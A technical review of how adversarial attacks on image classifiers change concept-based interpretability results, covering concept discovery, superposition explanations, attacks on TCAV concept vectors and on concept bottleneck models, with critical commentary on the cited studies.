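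The paper uses two versions. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activations and finds the directions along which the results vary most. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in $W$ or $M$, so its concepts cannot cancel each other out, which usually makes them easier to interpret.

Training a concept probe requires a named concept and examples of it. Factorisation instead finds components in the activations, and a person then names each component by looking at the image regions where it is strong. This method can therefore reveal changes that nobody thought to train a probe for. But it has no equivalent of held-out accuracy to show that a component named "windshield" detects windshields, and some components match nothing a person can name.

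### What changed inside the networks

The activations of the clean and attacked images pointed in increasingly different directions with each layer. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, their average cosine similarity was close to 0.2 after BIM or PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the activations less. The patch attack resembled BIM and PGD in the early layers but ended at about the same similarity as Carlini and Wagner's attack. The paper doesn't give the similarity between two unrelated photographs, so it is hard to judge how much of the original representation remains at 0.2.

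To compare concepts, Mikriukov and colleagues factorised the clean and attacked activations separately and matched each concept from the clean set with one from the attacked set. They scored each match by how much the highlighted image regions overlapped, and counted a concept as changed if the overlap fell below a threshold of 75%, 50% or 25%. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the fewest concepts by this measure. But two separate factorisations can differ even without an attack, and comparing two sets of clean photographs would have shown by how much.

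Their detailed example is an attack from "fire truck" to "taxi" on ResNet18:

- **Location.** The "windshield" concept highlighted different areas after the attack.
- **Weight.** The importance of a "cabin bottom" concept went from −7.61 to −24.97 under BIM and −27.45 under Carlini and Wagner's attack.
- **Rank.** The text says that "cabin bottom" fell from first to third under both attacks. The paper's own numbering of the concepts seems to put it fourth under BIM and still first under Carlini and Wagner's attack, so this example is doubtful.
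- **New concepts.** BIM produced a concept that the researchers could not interpret.

They then studied the perturbation in activation space, $\tilde\delta = \phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)$, which is the change in the activations caused by the change in the pixels. Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the principal components account for half of its variance. The table gives the percentages, with the approximate number of components in brackets.

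| Network (filters) | BIM | Carlini and Wagner | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (512) | 8.5% (44) | 6.5% (33) | 0.4% (2) |
| SqueezeNet (512) | 8.9% (46) | 9.4% (48) | 0.9% (5) |
| MobileNetV3 (960) | 3.7% (36) | 2.3% (22) | 0.7% (7) |
| ResNet18 (512) | 11.5% (59) | 10.4% (53) | 1.1% (6) |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | 2.6% (53) | 1.3% (27) | 0.3% (6) |

The component counts vary less than the percentages. The count for BIM is between 36 and 59 in every network, and ResNet50's percentages are low mainly because it has so many filters. The patch has all the lowest figures, as expected, because it adds much the same picture to every photograph. Ordinary activations also tend to vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so a comparison with clean images would be necessary to support the paper's conclusion that attacks consist of "few meaningful directions".

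### One or two directions are enough to change the label

The next experiment gives better evidence that a few directions matter. Mikriukov and colleagues used NMF to find three components of $\tilde\delta$. For each component $m$, scaled to length 1, they took a photograph's clean activations $z$ and added only the part of the perturbation that lies along $m$:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \gamma\,(\tilde\delta \cdot m)\,m$$

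They increased $\gamma$ gradually from zero and ran the later layers on the result. Usually one or two of the three components raised the network's confidence in the target label and lowered its confidence in the original one, though more slowly than the full perturbation did. The third usually supported the original label.

One direction can cause the error even though it takes dozens to explain half the variance, because variance measures the size of a change and not its effect on the label. Many of those dozens may hardly affect the label. PCA also subtracts the average first, which removes any shift that all the attacked images share, such as a common push towards "banana". NMF would keep that shift.

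With the full perturbation, BIM and PGD raised confidence in the target label to nearly 100%, while Carlini and Wagner's attack left it lower. BIM and PGD therefore went well past the decision boundary, though the description of the attacks doesn't make this clear. How far each attack went probably explains some of the difference in how they changed concepts.

The directions also depended more on the target than on the origin or the attack. For ResNet50 and the target "taxi", seven origins, three attacks and three components give 63 directions. These included two large groups of about 20 similar directions each, and both groups had vehicles, animals and fruit among their origins. There are 21 combinations of origin and attack, so each group is about as large as it would be if every combination contributed one direction to it. The patch directions, which the researchers compared separately,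 were the most distinct.

The method may exaggerate this result. NMF can't take negative numbers, so Mikriukov and colleagues set every fall in an activation to zero and kept only the rises. An attack from "pickup" to "taxi" presumably lowers activations that support "pickup" and raises those that support "taxi", so discarding the falls removes much of what depends on the original class. The paper also doesn't compare the directions for "taxi" with those for "banana". A disturbance common to all attacks could produce similar groups, although it wouldn't explain why moving along these directions raises confidence in the chosen target.

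### What a probe should show

For a linear probe at the layer in question, the change in the score is exactly

$$\Delta p = v \cdot \tilde\delta$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the attack moves the activations 10 units along a "taxi" direction. If the cosine between $v$ and that direction is 0.3, the attack raises the probe's score by 3. A "yellow" probe might well overlap this much with the "taxi" direction, because many taxis are yellow. Its score would then rise for an attacked photograph of a red fire truck, correctly reflecting a change in the activations even though the truck is still red.

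A probe can measure the activations correctly and still have the wrong name. Its direction might represent "yellow" or general evidence for "taxi", the same ambiguity that affected "sphere" and "tomato" in the CLIP experiment. Replacing $m$ with the probe's own vector in the intervention above would partly test this by showing whether the part of the perturbation that the probe detects can change the label. The paper didn't include this test, which would connect its discovered components to named concepts.

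The experiments by Mikriukov and colleagues don't show that interpretability methods are fragile, because the attacks changed the activations themselves. A method would be fragile if its result changed much more than the network's representation did. Dankworth and colleagues write that adversarial examples significantly alter a network's concept composition, and treat this as confirming that interpretability methods are fragile.

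The study covers only targeted white-box attacks on convolutional networks. Mikriukov and colleagues chose the layers for concept discovery by subjective judgement, and picked deep layers because the activations had changed most there. The results are therefore weak evidence about early layers or transformers such as CLIP's image encoder.

### Features or bugs

Mikriukov and colleagues took their hypothesis from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function of the input. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and a useful feature robust if it stays useful under the worst allowed perturbation. They argued that ordinary photographs contain useful features that are not robust. People can't see these features, but training a network only for accuracy does not discourage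 it from using them, and an attack can reverse them with a tiny perturbation.

Their main experiment used the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They perturbed each training image towards a wrong label and then gave it that label, so a dog that the network mistook for a cat was labelled a cat. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

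The new network was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Some of that accuracy could have come from perturbations that slightly strengthened visible features of the new label. A stricter version gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible dogs would call every real dog a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

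Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks without this property. Each step moved the image towards the wrong label for one network and towards the correct label for ten others. The attack still succeeded on 98.6% of the images, but only 0.8% also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. In Nakkiran's version of the relabelling experiment, a network trained on these images scored 2.5% on the real test set, compared with 23.7% with PGD. It had mostly learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels.

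Nakkiran also trained a vulnerable network on data with no fragile pattern to exploit. The task was to tell black images from white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel value, but a ResNet18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost all test images after pixel changes of 0.01.

The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said they had never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

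How common each kind is depends on the budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran each attacked image through four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. They measured how far the four networks' average output moved and divided this by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the attack exploited a quirk of one network, while a score of 1 means that it moved the other networks' average output as far as the typical difference between the two classes.

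| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The cut-off of 0.05 is arbitrary, but the trend is clear at other cut-offs too. At the common budget of 8/255, PGD almost always changes something that other networks also use.

This gives probe studies a useful check. Either kind of attack has to change the late activations of the network it fools, so a probe there may respond to both. A matching probe in a second, separately trained network should respond mainly to attacks on shared features. A simpler check would be to read the probe again after applying slight random crops, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. When Crawford and colleagues made such changes, 86% of the images built in Nakkiran's way returned to their original label,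 compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD images.

### Features that share directions

Another explanation looks at how networks store features. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents 100 features there, their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading feature $j$ by projecting the activations onto its unit direction $v_j$ then gives

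$$v_j \cdot z = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one photograph, but an attack can activate many at once. If "sphere" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features, and an attack raises each of those by 0.1, the "sphere" reading rises by 0.5 without any new evidence of a sphere.

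A linear probe can't separate a feature from the interference of other features, but later layers sometimes can. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives an example with three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. If one has strength 1 and the other two are absent, the projections for the absent two are −0.5. A network that sets negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly, but a linear probe for either absent feature shows a drop. In such a case, the probe's reading changes although the information the network uses does not. If all three features are equally active, they cancel out, and no probe or later layer could distinguish them from an empty input.

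In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them, which made the networks easier to attack. Training on adversarial examples reduced both the packing and the vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped, however, when features shared a direction in opposite pairs, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

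In real networks, nobody can count the true features, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct activations from a few active units out of many. The autoencoders reconstructed ResNet18's activations more accurately when the network had been trained to resist attacks, which suggests that its features overlap less. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active units from 126 to 351, while the single-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the interference account, but an autoencoder trained on clean photographs might also use more units simply because attacked activations are unfamiliar.

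Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the direction of attacks more exactly. If $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions that the last layer uses to score the target and original labels, the most efficient attack moves the activations $z$ to increase $(w_t - w_s) \cdot z$. In toy networks, PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the layer had enough dimensions for every class to have its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The formula may also explain the target-specific directions that Mikriukov and colleagues found, since every attack with "taxi" as its target shares the same $w_t$.

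The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and used the overlaps to predict how an attack would change the scores of labels other than its origin and target. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual changes when the layer had two activations, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. The two-activation network was only 59% accurate on clean images. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it.

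Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. His toy data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This plausibly explains why such training reduces overlap, since fewer features have to share the same space. But the set-up made the result likely. By a rough calculation, the attack's budget was five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so keeping the weak features would have helped little.

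Results from larger experiments contradict the simple version of the theory. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread over its units. Training on adversarial examples increased that number while making the network more robust when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity. The number fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The pattern held for several network designs, including ResNet18, and for images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs.

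## Concept activation vectors under attack

The probes in the experiments so far measured how strongly a concept was present in an image's activations. Kim and colleagues use only the vector $v$ of such a probe, called the concept activation vector (CAV), to measure whether moving the activations along it would raise a label's score. A high result for "striped" and "zebra" means that more stripe-like activations would make the network favour "zebra" more, but doesn't mean that any particular photograph contains stripes.

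### From a direction to a score

Let $h_k(z)$ be the score that the later layers give to label $k$ when the chosen layer's activations are $z$. The sensitivity of an image $x$ to the concept is the directional derivative of that score along $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{h_k(\phi(x) + t v) - h_k(\phi(x))}{t} = \nabla h_k(\phi(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score (testing with CAVs) is the share of a class's images, $X_k$, for which this number is positive:

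$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

The table shows the toy "striped" probe from earlier, with $v = (2, -1)$, applied to five zebra photographs. The last column uses a slightly different vector, $(1.9, -1)$, which the probe might learn from another set of negative examples.

| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" score | Sensitivity, first vector | Sensitivity, second vector |
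|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.5) | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 4 | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.39) | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

The sensitivities barely change, but the fifth changes sign, which lowers the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6. Some researchers instead use the average sensitivity, called the magnitude score, which here falls only from 0.38 to 0.35.

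Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs, typically 500, each with a new random set of negative examples. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. In one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, for example, they rejected CAVs for "dotted" based on this test, although those CAVs had given high scores for "zebra".

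The test is fairly easy to pass with enough runs. If the scores average 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the t-statistic is 1.3 after 20 runs (not significant) and 6.7 after 500 (significant). The test also replaces only the negative examples between runs, so a fault in the concept images affects every run and the test can't detect it.

### One gradient step to "zebra"

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on adversarial examples. They used a single targeted step of the fast gradient sign method to make a network label two sets of images "zebra". They made one set from random noise and the other by imperceptibly changing photographs of other things. They report 100% for the noise and 99% for the photographs, apparently the network's confidence in "zebra". The TCAV scores of both adversarial sets were distributed differently from those of real zebras, which score high for "striped".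 Kim and colleagues suggest recording the usual scores for each class and raising an alert when a suspicious image doesn't match them.

The appendix doesn't report the scores of the same images before the attack. Stripes might affect the "zebra" score differently in a photograph of a lemon than in one of a zebra, even without a perturbation. The difference could therefore come mostly from the original images rather than the attack.

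The result also does not show whether the network represented stripes in the attacked images. If the later layers were linear, the gradient would be the same for every image, and real and false zebras would get identical TCAV scores however much their activations differed. The different distributions show only that a small change in activations along the "striped" direction affects the "zebra" score differently for the attacked images than for real zebras.

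The proposed alert would also be hard to apply to a single suspicious image, because one image's TCAV score for any one CAV is either 0 or 1. Checking the image would require using many CAVs or measuring the size of its sensitivity to the concept.

We can't conclude much about iterative attacks from this, because the experiment took only one step and the appendix gives no budget. An attack that continued for 20 steps would push the image further past the decision boundary, where the gradient might look more or less like a real zebra's. An attacker could also try to evade the alert, as with the detectors that compare layers. This could be easier with an iterative attack than with a single step, because the attacker could adjust the image repeatedly to both fool the classifier and avoid detection.

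### Attacking the pictures that define the concept

Brown and Kvinge leave the network and the zebra photographs alone and perturb the pictures of stripes. They start by choosing a point $\mu$ in activation space. For an untargeted attack, this is the average activation of 1,000 unrelated photographs, and for a targeted attack, it is the average for pictures of another concept. For each concept picture $x_i$, projected gradient descent then searches for

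$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x_i + \delta) - \mu\|$$

with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. The formula includes neither the probe nor the TCAV score, so the same altered pictures should work against any method that trains a linear probe on them.

The main test used CAVs trained on 40 striped pictures from a collection of textures against 70 separate sets of 50 random ImageNet photographs. The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The table gives the magnitude scores of "striped" for "zebra" at four layers. Its last column gives the lowest score across six attacks aimed at other layers.

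| Layer | Clean pictures | Random noise | Attack on this layer | Strongest attack on another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Choosing the strongest of six attacks exaggerates the advantage in the last column. But an attacker doesn't need to know which layer the researcher will study.

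The targeted attack moved pictures of corgis towards the average activation for honeycomb textures. The magnitude score of "corgi" for the label "honeycomb" then rose above its clean value at all six layers tested, as if corgis mattered for recognising honeycombs. The same happened with dumbbells and a bubbly texture. The untargeted attack varied more in strength. It barely lowered the score of "scaly" for green snakes at one layer but lowered it a lot at the next.

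Perturbations made on InceptionV1 also lowered the "striped" score for zebras in MobileNetV2 and in a vision transformer, except at one of the transformer's five tested blocks. This suggests that the attack changes features that separately trained networks share.

These results are easier to interpret than those of an attack on the label. The network and the zebra photographs haven't changed, so the role of stripes in recognising zebras hasn't changed either, and the lower score is an incorrect measure of that role. The probe may still describe its training pictures accurately, since their activations have moved away from those of ordinary stripes, but it is a mistake to keep calling its vector "striped".

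The usual safeguards would probably miss this attack. Training CAVs with 70 random sets doesn't help, because each CAV learns from the same altered pictures. Kim and colleagues also suggest checking a CAV by generating a pattern that strongly activates it. When Brown and Kvinge tried this with attacked CAVs, the patterns still looked like stripes, honeycombs or scales, apart from some unnatural colours.

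### What random noise does to the same pictures

Brown and Kvinge also attacked faceted feature visualisation. This method generates an image that strongly activates one unit of a network, and uses a CAV to steer the image towards a concept. They used a variant of the Fréchet inception distance to measure the difference between two groups of these images. The distance compares the activations that the groups produce in another network, and is 0 for identical groups.

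| Visualisations | Distance to clean run 1 | Distance to clean run 2 | Distance to visualisations without a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run 1 | 0 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| Clean run 2 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Noise added to concept pictures | 1.21 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Concept pictures attacked | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.94 |

The attack produced distances of 1.39 and 1.34, compared with 0.26 between two clean runs. Gaussian noise, which involves no search for a damaging perturbation, produced distances about 86% as large as the attack's. The noise and attack visualisations were only 0.36 apart, not much more than the two clean runs.

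One likely reason is that only the concept pictures received noise. A linear classifier could then separate them from the negative examples by the noise instead of by stripes, and its CAV would partly represent noise. An adversarial perturbation could leave a similar trace. Adding the same noise to the negative examples would test this. If the visualisations became stripe-like again, most of the damage would have come from adding noise to only one set.

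The evidence for a weakness specific to adversarial attacks is stronger for TCAV. Noise lowered the magnitude score by 0.08 or less at three of the four layers, while attacks on those layers lowered it by 0.26 to 0.40. At mixed3b, however, noise alone lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62. The paper doesn't give the strength of the noise, so it isn't clear whether the noise and the attack changed the pictures by similar amounts.

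Brown and Kvinge conclude that concept methods are brittle even without an attacker, and that natural differences between concept pictures and training photographs could also mislead these methods. This probably matters more to most users than the vulnerability to attack, because few have to worry about someone tampering with their concept pictures, but many take those pictures from a different source than their negative examples.

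### The other half of the training set

The negative examples affect the CAV as much as the concept pictures do. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random vector that depends on which images a researcher happens to draw. The simplest kind of CAV is the average activation of the concept pictures minus that of the negative examples. Its mean and covariance are

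$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_N, \qquad \text{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

where $C$ stands for the concept and $N$ for the negatives, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of each group's activations, and $n$ is the number of images. Using more images shrinks the covariance but doesn't change the mean, which still depends on what the researcher chose as "not striped".

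Suppose striped pictures have average activations of $(4, 1)$ and random photographs have $(1, 1)$. The CAV is then $(3, 0)$. If the researcher uses images of pure noise as the negatives, and these average $(4, 0)$, the CAV becomes $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the first. Both are reasonable ways to distinguish stripes from something else, but they could give opposite TCAV scores.

Schnoor and colleagues attack the concept activation vector (CAV) itself. For each class, they choose a sign to avoid and adjust the vector so that as few sensitivities as possible have that sign. Counting signs gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a smooth sigmoid function. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 photographs, choosing different signs shifted the distributions of sensitivities for three classes.

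This is a weaker demonstration than Brown and Kvinge's, because the attack changes the vector directly and doesn't construct any images that would produce it. With thousands of activations to adjust and only three classes, a vector with almost any pattern of signs probably exists. To get a chosen $v$ by changing the negatives, an attacker would need images whose average activations were $\mu_C - cv$ for some positive $c$, and real images may not be able to produce that average. The formula shows that the negative set matters, but how much an attacker could achieve through it is untested. Applying Brown and Kvinge's method to the negatives instead of the stripes would be a good way to test this.

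### Averaging over more images and more runs

Most proposed remedies deal with random variation between negative sets. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that the variance of a CAV falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, text, tables and combined image-text models agreed. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as $N$ grew. They attribute this to images like the fifth zebra above, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that tiny changes in the CAV flip its sign.

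They therefore advise researchers who need a stable direction to train one CAV on as many random examples as possible, and those who need a stable TCAV score to divide the examples among several CAVs and average the scores. The variance of that average is inversely proportional to the number of CAVs.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice to divide the examples among several CAVs. Suppose that when one CAV uses all the examples, an image's average sensitivity is positive and twice its standard deviation. If the sensitivity is normally distributed, it is positive 98% of the time. If four CAVs share the examples, the standard deviation for each one doubles and the figure falls to 84%. Averaging over several CAVs therefore makes the score steadier but also pulls it towards 0.5.

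Their alternative keeps a single CAV and replaces the yes-or-no count with $\Phi(S(x)/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity across possible CAVs. If $\tau$ is 0.1 for all five zebras, the fifth contributes 0.54 with the first vector and 0.46 with the second. The overall score then falls from 0.71 to 0.69, instead of from 0.8 to 0.6.

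In tests on bird photographs, smoothed scores varied less than ordinary TCAV scores but ranked the concepts almost identically. Comparing birds with and without an attribute within each species, instead of pooling all species, had a larger effect and could considerably change the share of positive sensitivities. Smoothing removes some of the randomness but can't correct a CAV that has learned the species instead of the attribute.

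### Difference of means

Another remedy is to use the difference between the two average activations instead of training a classifier. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues that linear classifiers pick up "distractor" signals, which are unrelated to the concept but help separate the examples. Suppose stripes raise only the first activation, while bright backgrounds raise both activations equally. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the brightness, so its vector is $(1, -1)$. But adding stripes moves the activations along $(1, 0)$. The difference between the averages also points along $(1, 0)$ if both sets of examples are equally bright on average.

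TCAV measures what happens when the concept increases, so $(1, 0)$ is the better choice for it. For detecting stripes, $(1, -1)$ is better because background brightness doesn't affect the reading. The remedy therefore suits sensitivity scores more than the probe readings in the earlier experiments.

The averaging method is also fast. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over conventional training, and found that the method gave the most stable CAVs for a given computing time on tabular data. *FastCAV* (2025), which also uses averages, gave TCAV results similar to those of a trained classifier. In a test with automatically discovered concepts, the scores for the most important concepts were 0.78 and 0.73.

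However, a difference of means offers no obvious protection against altered concept pictures. If an attack moves the average activation of the corgi pictures 80% of the way to that of honeycombs, and the negatives stay the same, the new CAV is exactly 20% of the corgi CAV plus 80% of the honeycomb CAV. Using more negative examples or runs would only estimate this wrong direction more precisely.

### Adversarial CAVs and vectors that combine layers

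In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) use perturbations to improve the probe. Before training, they move every concept picture and random example one sign-gradient step in the direction that raises the score of its predicted label. This should make the two groups easier to separate. They then average the vectors of ten linear classifiers.

To test the result, they ranked photographs by their sensitivity and counted how many images of the right animals this retrieved. On the network VGG16, a "fins" CAV retrieved 18% of shark images on average with the ordinary method and 77% with theirs. For cats' tails, the figure rose from 52% to 81%, and its standard deviation over 50 random seeds fell from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points.

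Averaging may explain most of the improvement in stability. The mean of ten independent estimates has a standard deviation about 3.2 times smaller than that of a single estimate, which would reduce 20.9 to 6.6 and, for fins, 11.1 to 3.5. The reported figure for fins is 3.4. This comparison is rough because retrieval isn't a simple average, but Soni and colleagues don't report results for averaging without the gradient step. The test also can't distinguish a "fins" vector from a "shark" vector, since either would retrieve sharks.

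They also ran the kind of experiment missing from Kim and colleagues' appendix, perturbing test images iteratively until the label changed. They defined an image's distance from a CAV as the inverse of its sensitivity, and found that attacked images stayed closer to the new CAV than to the ordinary one. They consider this a sign of robustness. But if the attack changed how the network used fins, a good CAV should show that change, and they didn't check whether the attack had this effect. Sensitivity also depends on the vector's length, and their published algorithm doesn't scale the two vectors to the same length.

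He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, combine the CAVs from several layers into one vector, then translate that vector back into each layer's activations. Part of the training directly minimises the variance of the TCAV scores across layers. They report that the combined vector makes the scores steadier and less sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

Combining CAVs from different layers may give only limited protection against altered concept pictures, because the CAVs all learn from the same pictures and Brown and Kvinge's perturbations often worked at layers they weren't aimed at. A more direct check would be to train a second CAV on concept pictures from an independent source. If the two CAVs gave different results for "striped", at least one set of pictures would need a closer look, and an attacker would have to alter both sets to hide the problem.

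## Concept bottleneck models: changing the concepts, the label or both

A researcher who trains a probe on a finished network can't be sure that the network uses the concept. A concept bottleneck model removes that doubt by design. Its first part, $c$, turns an image into one number for each named concept, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and its second part, $h$, computes the label from those numbers alone:

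$$x \;\to\; c(x) \;\to\; h(c(x))$$

An attack that changes the label must therefore change at least some concept outputs. But concept outputs can change without changing the label, because many sets of concept outputs can lead to the same label.

### Probes built into the network

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that almost any network can become a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match human annotations. They tested this on two datasets. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. OAI has about 36,000 knee X-rays, where the label is a four-level grade of arthritis and the concepts are ten clinical measurements.

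Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Bigl[ L_Y\bigl(h(c(x_i)), y_i\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\bigl(c_j(x_i), a_{ij}\bigr) \Bigr]$$

where $L_Y$ is the label loss, $L_C$ is the concept loss and $a_{ij}$ is the annotation of concept $j$ in image $i$. A small $\lambda$ favours accurate labels over accurate concepts. Sequential training fits $c$ to the annotations first and then trains $h$ on its outputs, so the label never influences the concepts.

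If the concept layer is linear, each of its units computes a weighted sum of the activations below it, as a linear probe does. But training a concept bottleneck model also shapes the layers underneath to make the concepts easy to read. On the bird dataset, the concept outputs were wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 9% for linear probes that Koh and colleagues trained on an ordinary network.

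The concept outputs can still carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose a network outputs 0.90 for "black wings" on one species and 0.93 on another. Both mean that the wings are black, but $h$ can use the difference to tell the species apart. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists this "concept leakage" as the first major problem researchers found in these models. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), sequential training limits leakage because the concept part learns without regard to label accuracy. Koh and colleagues saw a likely symptom of leakage in a joint X-ray model with a small $\lambda$. When they replaced its concept outputs with the true values, its label error went up slightly.

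The bird annotations create another problem because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. A unit for "black wings" can therefore score well by recognising species whose wings are usually black, much as the "sphere" probe may have recognised tomatoes.

### Changing the concepts and keeping the label

Sinha and colleagues attacked bottleneck models in three ways, each meant to keep the label unchanged. Erasure turns off a concept the model had detected, introduction turns on concepts it had not detected, and confounding does both.

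A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose a model has two concepts, and the margin of "crow" over its only rival is

$$4 \times \text{black wings} + 3 \times \text{thick bill} - 3$$

With readings of 0.95 for "black wings" and 0.90 for "thick bill", the margin is 3.5. If an attack lowers "black wings" to 0.10 and leaves "thick bill" unchanged, the margin falls to 0.1, which is still positive, so the label remains "crow".

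In practice, the attack replaces the strict constraint on the label with a weighted sum of two terms, one that rewards changing the concepts and one that is meant to keep the label unchanged. The attack then takes sign-gradient steps until the label changes, the perturbation reaches its budget or it reaches the step limit.

Sinha and colleagues drew 500 test images from each of three datasets, CUB, OAI and ConceptMNIST, and skipped images with a wrong label or poor concept readings. ConceptMNIST adds 12 concepts to images of handwritten digits. Ten name the digit, and the other two record whether it has curved or straight lines. The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack erased, and the number of concepts it introduced as a percentage of those originally present.

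| Training | Erased: digits | Erased: birds | Erased: knees | Introduced: digits | Introduced: birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 114% | 33% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 71% | 30% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 102% | 31% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% | 18% | 13% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% | 13% | 23% |

Hybrid training fits only the concepts for the first half of the run, then trains both parts together. The 23% in the last column is doubtful, since another table in the paper gives 7% for what seems to be the same test.

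Jointly trained models were the most vulnerable in every column. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to spurious links between concepts and labels, which is plausible, but two other results weaken the comparison. Under the confounding attack on knees, the concept values moved by 1.06 on average in the sequential model and by 0.57 in the joint model. The joint bird model was also trained with a concept weight of 0.001, whereas Koh and colleagues had used 0.01. Without an attack, it got 13% of concepts wrong, compared with 3% for Koh and colleagues' model, so its vulnerability may come partly from poor concept training.

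For digits and birds, a concept counts as erased once its reading drops below 0.5. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.01, even though the first would hardly change the output of $h$. The knee results use a stricter test, which requires the concept's value to change by more than 2.

In a bottleneck model, a changed concept reading is wrong about the picture, but it is always correct about the network in one sense, because it is the number that $h$ receives. The doctor who sees a false bone spur is seeing a value the model used to compute the grade, though it had too little influence to change that grade.

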